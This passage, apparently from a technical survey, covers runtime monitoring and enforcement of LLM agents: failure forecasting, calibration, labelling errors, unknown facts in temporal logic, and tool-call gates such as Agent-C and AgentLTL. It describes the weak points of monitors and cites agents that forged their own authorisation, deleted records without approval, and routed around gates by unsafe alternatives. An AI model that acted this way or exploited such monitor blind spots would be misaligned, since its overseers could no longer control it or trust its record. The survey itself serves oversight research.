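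In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a small language model to read the prefix and answer "continue" or "alarm" after each step. When it answers "alarm", the model also identifies the faulty step and the agent responsible. They train it on about 2,300 runs by teams of agents on mathematics, programming and research tasks. Each failed run is labeled with its decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have led to success.

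The training starts with pairs of prefixes that differ by a single step. The shorter prefix stops just before the decisive error and is labeled "continue", while the longer one includes the error and is labeled "alarm". The model therefore has to learn what distinguishes that step. A second stage rewards the model for naming the right step and agent.

On test runs from the same collection, the trained model raised a false alarm in 2.4% of successful runs and identified the exact faulty step in 59.5% of failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison, identified nearly as many faulty steps (54.0%) but raised false alarms in 43.2% of successful runs. For an overseer, the main benefit of training was therefore far fewer needless interruptions.

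The low false alarm rate may not hold for other agents. Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on an outside collection, where it found the faulty step in 57.7% of cases, but that collection contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. They also created some of the failures in their own data artificially, by replacing a step in a successful run with a faulty one and letting the agents continue from there. Such errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

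The model also detects errors only after they happen, so its alarm can prevent later steps but not the faulty one. If an agent works from a wrong figure, an alarm after that step may still save the run. In the migration, the decisive error could be the unapproved deletion, and the alarm would come after the records were gone. Like Sadhuka and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues define a good run as one that completes its task, but an agent can complete the migration while violating rule 1.

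Because the answer is only "continue" or "alarm", an overseer can't tell a 10% risk from a 40% one. To treat those cases differently, the overseer needs a predictor that gives a probability, and some evidence that the probability is right.

### Checking whether 10% means 10%

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted event occurs. To check this, the company collects prefixes for which the predictor gave a risk of about 10% and counts how many of those runs ended in a violation. It then does the same for other levels of risk.

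The check should use only one prefix from each run for each level of risk, because a run that stays at 10% for 50 steps provides 50 prefixes but only one outcome. Even with 200 separate runs, of which 20 ended in a violation, the 95% Wilson interval is about 7% to 15%. For a predicted risk of 0.1%, 200 runs would most likely contain no violations, so the company would learn little about whether the figure was right.

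Wang and colleagues describe their risk estimates for the driving simulator as well calibrated, citing a rise in the estimated risk of a collision from 47% to 57% when another road user with priority was ahead. The estimate moved in the right direction, but to demonstrate calibration they would also need to show that about 57% of such drives ended in a collision.

A calibrated predictor may still be useless. If 10% of all migrations end in a violation, a predictor that gives every prefix a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help an overseer choose which runs to examine.

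Calibration doesn't limit false alarms either. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 runs, the estimated chance of success falls to 10% at some point, and 90 of those 900 runs succeed anyway. The estimate is calibrated, because 10% of those runs succeed. If 60 of the other 100 runs also succeed, a monitor that stops every run when its estimate falls to 10% will stop 90 of the 150 successful runs, a false alarm rate of 60%. In the experiments by Sadhuka and colleagues, monitoring with recalibrated scores produced more false alarms than the chosen rate allowed.

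Forecasts become harder to check once a monitor acts on them. If it stops a run at a predicted risk of 40%, nobody finds out how the run would have ended. If it adds a warning and the agent then complies, the forecast may have been wrong or the warning may have worked. The company can let some test runs continue without intervention in an environment where a violation does no damage, but the results apply to real runs only if the agent behaves the same way in both.

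The agent's behaviour also changes over time. A new model version, a reworded prompt, an additional tool or a different kind of task can all change how often a given prefix leads to a violation. Suppose the company switches to a model that is less likely to wait for approval. Prefixes that used to lead to a violation 10% of the time may now do so 30% of the time, but a predictor trained on the old runs will still give 10%. More data from the old agent would not help. Sadhuka and colleagues' guarantee likewise assumes that new runs resemble those used to set the limit.

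The company therefore has to repeat the check after every significant change, and the agent may change again before the check is finished. At 20 successful migrations a week, the company would need 15 weeks to collect the 299 runs required for a 1% false alarm rate. If it replaced the model after ten weeks, it would have to start again.

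## Undecided because the evidence is weak

A monitor can be undecided about the past as well as the future. For example, it may be unable to determine whether a person approved the deletion before the agent carried it out. The labelling function, which turns messages and tool calls into facts, may have misread the person's message or failed to determine what it meant. The approval may be missing from the record. If several agents share the work, the approval may not yet have reached the agent that has to act on it.

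### Labelling errors

Alamdari and colleagues measured how accurately six language models labelled events in their three text-based environments. In the simulated laboratory, all six were 98% to 99% accurate. In the cooking environment, the smallest model reached 87% and the others 98% or 99%. In the truck-delivery environment, every model scored between 77% and 79%, and the largest did no better than the others.

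Labelling errors add up over a run, as false alarms do when forecasts are repeated. If labels are 98% accurate and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 labels is 64%.

The damage from a labelling error depends on the rule and on whether the labeller misses an event or reports one that never happened. Rule 1 forbids deletion before approval, and a missed approval can do as much lasting damage there as a false one. If the labeller misses an approval and recognises no other before the agent deletes the records, the verdict is permanently "violated". Rule 2 requires the agent to close any access it opens. A missed closing only keeps that obligation open until the labeller recognises a later one, but a false closing removes the obligation while the database is still open.

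The reset in TRAC, the progression algorithm by Alamdari and colleagues, keeps one wrong label from ending the monitoring permanently. It doesn't correct the verdict already given, and it helps little on rule 1. If the labeller missed the approval, the first deletion produces a false alarm. The reset then restores the rule without any record of the approval, so a second deletion produces another false alarm. After a false "approve" label, the reset doesn't help at all, because on rule 1 the monitor must not reset after "satisfied".

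The better repair is to correct the label and replay the trace from that step. TRAC does not do this automatically. Its labelling function reads the whole history but returns only the facts that hold at the current step, so the label at step 3 does not change if the person later writes "that wasn't an approval". The company would have to store the trace and restart the monitor from step 3.

### Language models as judges and as labellers

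A company could skip labels and formulas and simply ask a language model whether the agent followed the rules. Alamdari and colleagues compared that approach with their own. They had several language-model agents carry out tasks in the three environments, with instructions to obey rules about the order of events, and then had four kinds of auditor search the logs for violations:

- a language model that received the log and the rules in ordinary language
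- the same, with examples of compliance and violation for each rule
- the same, with the examples and a perfect list of the facts that held at each step
- TRAC with reset, using a language model only to label the facts

They scored each auditor over 40 runs by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported violations that are real) and recall (the share of real violations that the auditor reports):

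F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An auditor that reports ten violations, six of them real, and misses two other real ones has a precision of 60%, a recall of 75% and an F1 score of about 0.67.

TRAC with a language model as labeller consistently had the highest scores. Even with a small model as labeller, it outperformed the largest models working as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges the perfect list of facts did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that their main difficulty was keeping track of events over time rather than recognising them.

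A second set of experiments used artificial traces to isolate that difficulty. Each step was a sentence such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", which needs no interpretation. The models had to decide whether a complete trace satisfied a rule. Half of the traces did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The simple rule required event A, then event B at some later step. The complex rule was a tree of 16 alternative sequences of events.

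| What varied | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| steps between A and B, from 1 to 1,000 | smaller models got worse from about 10 steps and fell almost to guessing; frontier models stayed accurate | smaller models fell to guessing; frontier models got worse too |
| rules to judge at once, from 1 to 20 | smaller models got markedly worse | frontier models got worse too |
| facts described at each step | smaller models got worse; frontier models stayed accurate | frontier models got worse too |

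Rewording the rules, or adding the LTL formula to the prompt, did not reliably help.

Some features of these experiments favour TRAC. The correct answers in the log comparison came from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels and the reset. The reset has its own way of counting repeated violations, so a judge that read the rule differently would have lost points. In the artificial traces, the models had no tools. A judge that could write and run a short program to check the order of events might do much better, although it would then be building its own monitor. The models named in the log comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

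Splitting the work between a language model and a formula is still attractive for the migration, because hundreds of steps may separate the approval from the deletion. The model only has to label whether each message approves the deletion, and the formula tracks the order. However, a wrong label can lead to a wrong verdict.

### Labellers that may abstain

A labeller that has to answer "approval" or "no approval" will guess when a message is ambiguous, so it can be allowed to abstain instead. In *selective prediction*, a classifier answers only when its uncertainty is below some limit. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) traces this idea to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

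*SCOPE* (2026) and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) apply it to language models that judge answers. Both set the limit so that the error rate among the judgments the models give stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. A company could do the same for approvals by collecting messages whose meaning people have already established, running the labeller on them, and finding the most permissive limit at which the answers are still reliable enough. To show with 95% confidence that a given limit keeps errors below 5%, it needs at least 59 answers with no errors, or 93 with one error. If it tries many limits on the same messages, it needs more answers, because one limit may look good by luck.

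The guarantee covers only the average error rate, so the rate for one label can be much higher. Suppose the labeller answers for 900 messages and gets 45 wrong, which is 5%. If it labelled only 50 messages as approvals, all 45 errors could be among them, and nine out of ten "approvals" would be false. For rule 1, the company should limit the error rate among the "approval" labels separately. The guarantee also assumes that new messages resemble the ones used to set the limit.

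Abstaining also can't remove errors that the labeller makes confidently. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) counted these errors for several language models that compare pairs of answers. On one collection, GPT-4.1 made 1,200 judgments with at least 90% confidence, and 72 of them were wrong, making up 53% of all its errors. On a harder collection, 36 of its 162 confident judgments were wrong. Abstaining only below 90% confidence would have let all these errors through.

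A labeller may also be quite sure of a verdict when the evidence conflicts. If the person wrote "approved" at 13:50 and "hold off for now" at 13:55 in another channel, the labeller may rely on only one of the messages. *Cherry-pick Override* reports that language-model judges use non-committal verdicts too little, even when their instructions allow them. A confidence limit doesn't catch the conflict, because the judge's confidence doesn't reveal it. The paper therefore uses a separate controller to decide whether to release the judge's verdict.

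In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, an uncertain judge searches the web for more evidence and abstains only if it is still uncertain. The migration's labeller could likewise check the company's approval system before abstaining. If it does abstain, the monitor has to continue with a fact labelled neither true nor false.

### How an unknown fact passes through a rule

Ordinary LTL monitors have no place for such a fact. If an event's list of facts lacks "approve", the monitor takes it that no approval happened. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, replace each fact with two: "known to be true" and "known to be false". If an event has neither, the fact is unknown. The connectives then work as follows, and the negation of an unknown fact is also unknown:

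| First part | Second part | "and" | "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| false | unknown | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The formula φ U ψ (φ until ψ) is true if ψ is known to hold at some step and φ is known to hold at every earlier step. It is false if, for every step, either ψ is known to fail there or φ is known to have failed earlier. Otherwise it is unknown. The weak until in rule 1 is also true if φ is known to hold forever.

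Suppose that at step 3 of the migration, the person sends a voice message that the labeller can't make out. Write *a* for "the message was an approval" and R₁ for rule 1. Progression, which rewrites the rule after each event, gives:

| Step | Event | Residual obligation | What could still settle the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | snapshot | R₁ | an approval or a deletion |
| 2 | open access | R₁ | an approval or a deletion |
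| 3 | unreadable message | *a* ∨ R₁ | a clear approval, or finding out what the message said |
| 4 | delete | *a* | finding out what the message said |

If a clear approval came at step 4 instead, the residual would become "*a* or true", which simplifies to true, so the unreadable message would no longer matter.

Because of the residual at step 3, a single unreadable message prevents the monitor from reporting any later violation of rule 1. An unapproved deletion at step 4 would have produced "violated" without the message, but it now produces only "unknown", as does every later one.

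Ferrando and Malvone's monitor makes this visible by adding a third automaton to the LTL3 construction, which recognises prefixes that could still lead to a permanently unknown result. Three of the monitor's six verdicts are final: satisfied, violated and permanently unknown. The other three are "unknown, but never violated", "unknown, but never satisfied", and a verdict for prefixes after which all three final results are possible. After step 3, the verdict on rule 1 is "unknown, but never violated". Ferrando and Malvone note that this holds only from the monitor's point of view. The agent can still violate the rule, but the monitor can no longer prove it. After the deletion, the verdict is permanently unknown.

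They show that whenever their monitor reports "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with complete information would give the same verdict. This protects against missing facts but not false ones. If the labeller wrongly reports the voice message as a known approval, the monitor's verdict will be wrong, as any other monitor's would be.

### Why unknown facts need names

A plain "unknown" can discard information. Suppose the company requires the agent's next action after a reply to be logging it if it was an approval, and asking again if it wasn't. After the unreadable message, the agent does neither and takes another snapshot, so it has broken one of the two rules whatever the message said. If the monitor marks each rule "unknown", the combined verdict is also unknown. If it keeps the name *a* for "the message was an approval", the combined verdict is "not *a*, and *a*", which is false, and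 the monitor can report the violation.

*Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) presents monitors that keep such names for numbers as well as facts. In its example, the last three readings of a processor's load must not add up to more than 15. The first reading is missing, but it must lie between 1 and 5. The next three are 4, 5 and 7. A monitor that stores only the possible range of the running total adds 7, subtracts the missing reading, and gets a total between 12 and 20, which could be above or below the limit. If the monitor instead stores the missing reading as *x*, the new total is *x* + 9 + 7 − *x* = 16, so the limit has certainly been exceeded.

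To decide on a verdict, the monitor can pass its formulas to a solver, a program that searches for values of the unknowns that make them true. If no values allow the rule to hold, the monitor can rule out "satisfied". Assumptions about the system can rule out more values. For instance, if every valid approval creates a ticket within a minute and no ticket has appeared after two minutes, *a* must be false, and the monitor can then report the unapproved deletion.

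Named unknowns can accumulate over a long run. Kallwies and colleagues show that the monitor can summarise them in a fixed amount of memory if the rules use only true-or-false facts or only linear arithmetic, but not always if the rules mix the two. In tests on recorded heartbeats, their monitors gave precise results again after a gap in the data, whereas monitors that stored ranges did not recover even from a short gap.

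### Gaps in the record

If part of the log is missing, the monitor may not even have evidence that a message came, which an unreadable message would provide. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci, 2013) discusses gaps that arise when software switches its monitor off for a while to save computing time, and methods that estimate how likely a violation is despite the gap. With AI agents, a gap may arise because an approval came by phone or because the agent worked through a command line that nobody logged. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent benchmarks it examined also have gaps, since they rarely record approvals and never record times.

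A monitor can handle a gap in the log by tracking every state the missing events could have led to. For rule 1, the possible states are *waiting*, *approved* and *broken*. Suppose the log has a gap after step 2. During the gap, the agent may have done nothing relevant, received approval, or deleted records without approval, so all three states are possible. An approval now would turn *waiting* into *approved*, and a deletion would turn it into *broken*. Either event leaves both *approved* and *broken* possible, and no later event can rule out either one. Rule 1 was strongly monitorable with a complete log, but this single gap makes a definite verdict impossible.

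Gorostiaga and Sánchez describe the same effect in general terms in *Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts*. When some events are unknown, a monitor has to report a set of possible verdicts, and imprecise observations can make a rule harder to monitor. Information from outside the log can shrink the set. If the old records still exist after the gap and nobody can restore deleted ones, the agent can't have deleted them all. If the agent deletes either all of the records or none, this rules out *broken*, and an approval would then settle the verdict.

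Bollig defines a monitor's verdict by what an observer knows. The verdict is "true" if the rule holds in every run that fits the observations, "false" if it fails in every such run, and "?" otherwise. A monitor can detect an event it missed only if the event leaves a trace. For example, an approval may be given by phone. If the approver's software always adds a ticket at the next step, the monitor detects the approval one step late. If the approver files the ticket whenever there is time, the monitor will detect the approval eventually, but no deadline can be given in advance. If the call leaves no trace, runs with and without the approval look identical, and the monitor can never determine whether it was given.

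### Events that have not arrived yet

When several agents work in parallel, a complete log may exist but not help the agent that has to decide. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a coding team. A test agent and a security agent check a proposed change to a program, and a third agent, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The tests pass, and the committer receives the result. Then a further test fails, but the committer decides before the message about the failure arrives.

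A monitor that reads one log of all events, sorted by the time of sending, would find the failure before the decision and would block the merge. The committer can't apply that rule, because it doesn't have the message. Causal Past Logic therefore evaluates a rule only over events that the deciding agent could have learned of, either because they were its own or because a chain of messages connects them to it. The condition for the test agent reads:

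@TestRunner(status ≠ failed S status = passed)

"@TestRunner" refers to the latest event of the test agent that the committer can see. The operator S, "since", means that the status was "passed" at some point and has not been "failed" since then. The full condition has a similar part for the security agent and also requires both results to be for the version now up for merging.

Each agent keeps a list, called a vector clock, of how many of every other agent's events it has learned of. It attaches this list to every message, along with the latest facts it has about each agent. Suppose the test agent reports the pass in its 4th event and the failure in its 6th. After the first report, the committer's count for the test agent is 4. When a message with a count of 6 arrives, the committer replaces its facts about the test agent with the newer ones. If the report of the pass arrives after the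 report of the failure, the committer ignores its outdated facts. The committer can also learn of the failure from another agent that already has the information, because that agent includes it in its next message. Bollig proves that each agent computes the correct value of its conditions for its visible past, and has checked the proof by computer using Lean.

The answer is definite, but it concerns a narrower question. Suppose one agent in the migration handles approvals and another deletes records. The person withdraws the approval at 14:04, and the deleting agent acts at 14:05, before it has been told. The deletion was legitimate given what that agent had been told, although the approval no longer stood. To prevent this, the company has to make the deleting agent wait for a fresh confirmation before it acts, because a better formula won't help. Bollig likewise points out that a stricter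 policy needs additional synchronisation between the agents.

Causal Past Logic also has no value for "unknown". If the committer has never heard from the security agent, any basic statement about that agent's status counts as false. A condition that requires "status = cleared" then blocks the merge, which is the cautious result, but "not (status = critical)" is true and allows it. People who write such conditions should therefore require positive evidence. Bollig has built a prototype but leaves tests on realistic agent workflows to future work.

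### Two fields in a verdict

Most monitors use one symbol for both kinds of indecision. In RV-LTL, "presumably violated" on rule 2 means that the agent has left access open so far, even if the record is perfect. In their study of combining several monitors' verdicts, Kekatos and colleagues use the same symbol when a violation rests on a heuristic. An overseer who receives only the symbol can't tell whether the agent needs to close access to comply with the rule or someone needs to check the evidence.

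Kekatos and colleagues did not build the two-part verdict that they consider necessary for systems with both kinds of indecision. A simple version for the migration could have "satisfied", "violated" or "undecided" as the truth status, computed with the likelier reading of each doubtful label. The confidence status would be "firm" if every plausible reading of the doubtful labels gave the same truth status, and "weak" otherwise. For rule 1, the combinations are:

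| Truth status | Confidence | Situation | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| undecided | firm | the person has not replied, and the agent has deleted nothing | an approval or a deletion |
| undecided | weak | the person sent an ambiguous message, probably not an approval; the agent has deleted nothing | asking the person, or an approval or a deletion |
| satisfied | firm | the person pressed the approval button | nothing |
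| satisfied | weak | the person sent an ambiguous message, probably an approval | asking the person, or a clear approval before any deletion |
| violated | firm | the agent deleted the records before the person replied | nothing |
| violated | weak | the agent deleted the records after an ambiguous message, probably not an approval | asking the person |

A doubtful label doesn't always make the verdict weak. If the person sends an ambiguous message and then presses the approval button before any deletion, rule 1 is satisfied on either reading, so confidence in the verdict is firm.

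Calling a fact "firm" also assumes that its source is genuine. In the experiment where an agent forged its own authorisation, the record showed a clear authorisation. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by recording who issued each authorisation and accepting only those issued by someone other than the agent.

The confidence status can also be a number. Herd, Kelly and Stolle (2026), in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace each true-or-false fact with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* observations for the fact and *s* against it, they are

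belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Three observations for an approval and one against give a belief of 0.50 and an uncertainty of 0.33. Thirty for and ten against give a belief of 0.71 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Reporting both cases as a probability of 75% would hide that difference. The monitor reports a definite verdict only if belief or disbelief is high enough and uncertainty is low enough. A company that required a belief of at least 0.7 and an uncertainty of at most 0.2 would accept the approval only in the second case.

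Dependent observations distort the result, as they do in the sequential test, because 40 readings of the same ambiguous message provide hardly more evidence than one. Herd and colleagues let the user choose how to combine observations, and the user can add up independent ones and average those that depend on each other. If the question is whether a person gave approval, a reply from that person would be stronger evidence than any number of further readings.

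## What an overseer can do while the verdict is open

The agent can keep acting while the verdict is undecided. Meanwhile, an overseer can let the run continue, stop it, refuse or add individual actions, pause the agent, restore an earlier state, or hand the decision to a person. Each response changes which events can come next, and therefore which verdicts are still possible.

*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) separates three uses of a monitor. In runtime verification, the monitor only reports. In runtime adaptation, it may let a violation happen and then acts to limit the effects. In runtime enforcement, it stands between the program and the outside world and prevents the violation. In the data migration, software that closes the database after rule 3's ten minutes have run out is an example of adaptation, and software that blocks an unapproved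 deletion is an example of enforcement, applied to rule 1.

### Which events the overseer controls

The overseer can let the run continue, which requires no extra software and often settles the verdict. Rule 1 forbids deletion before approval, so either the approval or an unapproved deletion will settle it. The overseer wants to prevent the unapproved deletion, but whether that is possible depends on the event.

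Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, divide events into those that an enforcement program can prevent and those that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, replace this division with a finer ordering of levels of control, because a monitor may be able to suppress an action, insert it, or only observe it. For the migration, the overseer's control looks like this:

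| Event | Can the overseer prevent it? | Can the overseer cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| open access | yes | yes |
| approve | no | no, because an inserted approval would be a forgery |
| delete | yes, before it takes effect | yes, but no rule requires it |
| close access | yes | yes, with the right credentials |
| time passes | no | no |

### Stopping the run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* examines what a monitor can enforce if it can only stop a program that is about to violate a rule. Such a monitor observes a single run and can't base its decisions on future steps. It must therefore stop the program before any step that would leave the rule broken if the run ended there. It must do so even if a later step could repair the problem, because the program might never take that step. It must also reject every violating run after a finite number of steps. Schneider proves that only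 safety rules meet these conditions.

Rule 2, which requires the agent to close any access it opens, is not a safety rule. A run that ended just after the agent opened access would violate it, so a monitor that can only stop the agent would have to stop it before it opened any access. That enforces the stricter rule "never open access", which guarantees compliance with rule 2 but makes the migration impossible. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the original one, but may also forbid compliant runs; a rule that forbids everything is the extreme case.

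Schneider gives the example of a seller who must provide a service once a customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but it can't make the seller provide the service.

Stopping a run for good also settles its open verdicts, because nothing further can happen. If the overseer stops the migration after step 2, the run complies with rule 1 because the overseer has prevented an unapproved deletion, but it violates rule 2 because the database is left open.

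### Refusing a single action

A gate is less drastic because it lets the run continue. Basin and colleagues describe one in which the monitor must approve each action it controls before the program takes it. If the monitor blocks an action, the program can try a different one.

The gate does not need to predict how the run will end. Let u be the prefix so far and a the proposed action. The gate computes the LTL3 verdict on ua, the prefix with the action added, and refuses the action if that verdict is "violated". For rule 1, it works as follows:

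| Prefix | Proposed action | Verdict if executed | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| snapshot, open access | close access | undecided | permit |
| snapshot, open access | delete | violated | refuse |
| snapshot, open access, approve | delete | satisfied | permit |

The gate either allows or blocks each step, although the verdict on the run stays undecided until someone approves. If the labels are correct and every deletion has to pass through the gate, the agent can't violate rule 1, so the overseer can leave the verdict open indefinitely without risking an unapproved deletion.

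The monitor must not record a refused action as if it had happened. Because "violated" is permanent, a monitor that updated its state for the refused deletion would report a violation for the rest of the run, even though the records were still there. The gate therefore tests each action on a copy of the monitor's state and keeps the updated copy only if it permits the action.

For rule 2, the same gate permits every action, because no finite prefix proves a violation. The agent can open access, finish its task and end the run with the database still open. A system model helps a little, since in the example of the disabled closing tool it lets the gate refuse a deletion while access is open. But refusing actions never makes the agent close access, so another part of the system has to add that step.

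Rule 3, which sets a ten-minute deadline for closing access, does have bad prefixes, but a gate can't enforce it either. Basin and colleagues show why with two timed rules:

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for at least three time units. A gate can enforce this by refusing logins until enough time has passed.
- A delivery must follow every request within three time units. A gate can't enforce this, because the violation happens when the clock advances, and there is no action to refuse.

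A gate can enforce a rule only if every violation comes from an event that the gate can prevent. Rule 2 and the freeze rule, which forbids closing access after a freeze, are both safety rules, but together they fail this test because the gate can't stop the security team from ordering a freeze while access is open. To be safe, the gate would have to refuse to open access in the first place. Basin and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide whether a rule is enforceable in this sense if a finite automaton describes the rule, though this can take a lot of computation.

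### Adding actions and holding them back

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. It requires such a monitor to be sound (the actions it lets through always comply with the rule) and transparent (it doesn't change the meaning of a run that already complies).

In one of their examples, a program acquires a resource, uses it and releases it, and a new policy allows only one use. If the program attempts a second use, a monitor that can only stop the program would leave the resource unreleased. A monitor that can also insert actions releases the resource and then stops the program. The software around the migration agent could do the same for rule 2 by closing any open access whenever a run ends, including when an overseer stops it.

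Any action the monitor inserts has to be harmless even if the agent also takes it. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a cable car whose passengers must show a ticket either before or after boarding. The monitor can insert "show ticket" when someone boards, because showing it twice is allowed. Closing a database twice is usually harmless too, but the agent may still be copying records if the monitor closes it early, so the end of the run is the safest time. The software also needs a time limit, because the run doesn't end if the agent hangs.

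A monitor that can suppress and insert actions can hold them back and release them later. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker call this kind of monitor an edit automaton in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. The monitor lets the program continue as if its actions had taken effect, then releases them once the whole sequence complies. Databases handle transactions in a similar way. Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method can enforce every safety rule and some liveness rules, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit".

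They also consider a rule of the same form as rule 2, that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. With one resource, the monitor can hold back each opening until the program closes the resource, and then release both actions. With two resources, the program could open both, close and reopen the first, close and reopen the second, and keep alternating like this forever. It closes everything it opens, so the run complies. But after the start, the two resources are never both closed, so the monitor would never release anything.

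For the migration, holding actions back fails even with a single database. If the monitor reported that access was open without opening it, the agent's next query would return no records. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with the example of a program that sends an email and needs the reply before it can continue. The monitor can't wait for the reply before deciding whether to send the email, because no reply will come until the email is sent.

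Their 2003 report also covers monitors that must release each action of a compliant run before the next one occurs. This condition suits programs that need the result of one action before choosing another, including most language-model agents, where the model receives the result of each tool call before it requests the next. If the program can produce any sequence of actions, such a monitor can enforce only safety rules, even if it can suppress and insert actions. An overseer can hold back the agent's final message, but usually not the steps before it.

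### Pausing

A pause keeps the run open, but the agent can't act and so produces no events. Suppose the overseer pauses the migration at step 2 because the agent might delete the records without approval. An hour later, the prefix is still "snapshot, open access", the verdict on rule 1 is still undecided, and the overseer has learned nothing about what the agent would have done next.

A pause can settle the verdict only if evidence arrives from outside the agent. For example, the person may approve the deletion or explain an ambiguous message, or another agent's delayed message may arrive. The overseer should ask for the missing evidence when pausing the run. Sometimes the passage of time is the evidence. If a rule forbids deletion only during the first 20 minutes, the overseer can pause the agent until that period ends, and the verdict becomes "satisfied".

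But a pause can also cause a violation. If the agent opens access at 14:02 and the overseer pauses it at 14:05, the run violates rule 3 at 14:12 because the paused agent can't act to prevent it. Schneider observes that a monitor can stop a program but not the passage of time. Stopping the program can therefore enforce a deadline measured in program steps, but not one measured in seconds.

Before pausing, the overseer should therefore check what the agent still has to do. At 14:05, rule 2 still requires the agent to close the access, and the countdown for rule 3 has seven minutes left. The overseer could have the surrounding software close the access, pause the agent, and reopen the access once the approval arrives. If the approval never comes and nobody resumes the run, the run still complies with both rules.

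### Half-finished work and rollback

Stopping or pausing an agent can leave its work half done. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) warn in *AgentLTL* that ending a run in the middle of a multi-step transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state, which may itself cause harm. If the overseer stops the database migration partway through, some customer records may be in the old database and others in the new one.

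One remedy is rollback, which returns the system to a saved state called a checkpoint. The snapshot at step 1 of the migration is a checkpoint for the records. If the agent deletes them without approval, the company can restore them. The verdict would still be a violation of rule 1, because the trace would still contain a deletion before approval. A company that considers a quickly reversed deletion harmless needs a rule that limits how long records may be missing.

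The monitor's state must match what the company restored. If the company restores only the records, access to the database is still open, and a monitor reset to step 1 would no longer track the agent's obligation to close it. If the company also returns the access settings to their step 1 state, the database is closed and the agent no longer has to close it.

If the company restores the agent's conversation to its earlier state along with the records, the conversation will no longer include the failed attempt, and the model may try the same deletion again. If the company leaves the conversation as it was, the model will proceed as if the records were gone unless someone tells it that they are back.

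Rollback can't reverse everything. Restoring a snapshot may overwrite changes other people have made since, and it can't recall an email the agent has sent. It is safer to test an action on a copy of the system's state before letting it take effect.

### Gates for language-model agents

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a gate that checks each tool call while the language model is generating it. A typical rule requires a customer-service agent to identify the user before it looks up an order, and the order must belong to that user. The check has four steps:

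1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. Agent-C adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula.
3. A solver determines whether the call complies with the rules.
4. If it does, the call runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another.

With open-weight models, Agent-C can return to the start of the rejected call and continue from there. With models available only through a company's servers, it has to send the whole prompt again. If the model doesn't produce a compliant call within a set number of attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the prompt.

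Developers can also write rules like rule 2, such as one requiring the agent to close every file it opens. Agent-C checks these rules when the agent tries to finish. If the agent hasn't made a required call, the run ends with an error status. This settles the verdict and alerts whoever is responsible, but leaves the file open.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. These are the results for two leading models of 2025:

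| Model | Compliance without Agent-C | Compliance with it | Compliant task completion without Agent-C | Compliant task completion with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The perfect compliance is unsurprising, because Agent-C runs no call that breaks its rules. The higher completion rates are more informative, since refusals could easily have stopped agents from finishing their tasks. However, a task counted as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so some of the gain may come from tasks that the agents would otherwise have finished by breaking a rule.

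Dantas and colleagues describe a much less favourable result from another study on τ-bench. Its gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding comes from one study and needs replication. Agent-C may have done better because its rules left fewer unsafe alternatives, or because it had the model generate new calls until one complied. Finding out which would require testing both gates with the same agents and rules.

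AgentLTL, the system by Elkoussy and Perez, checks each proposed call against the rules that a prefix can violate. It leaves "eventually" rules until the end of the run. Elkoussy and Perez compared three settings:

- **No gate:** the system scores the run only after it ends.
- **Block and warn:** the gate blocks a violating call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it unchanged.
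- **Soft block:** the gate blocks violating calls and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

The experiments covered seven models and twelve kinds of task, with 360 runs per model in each setting. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied.

| Model | No gate | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
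| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
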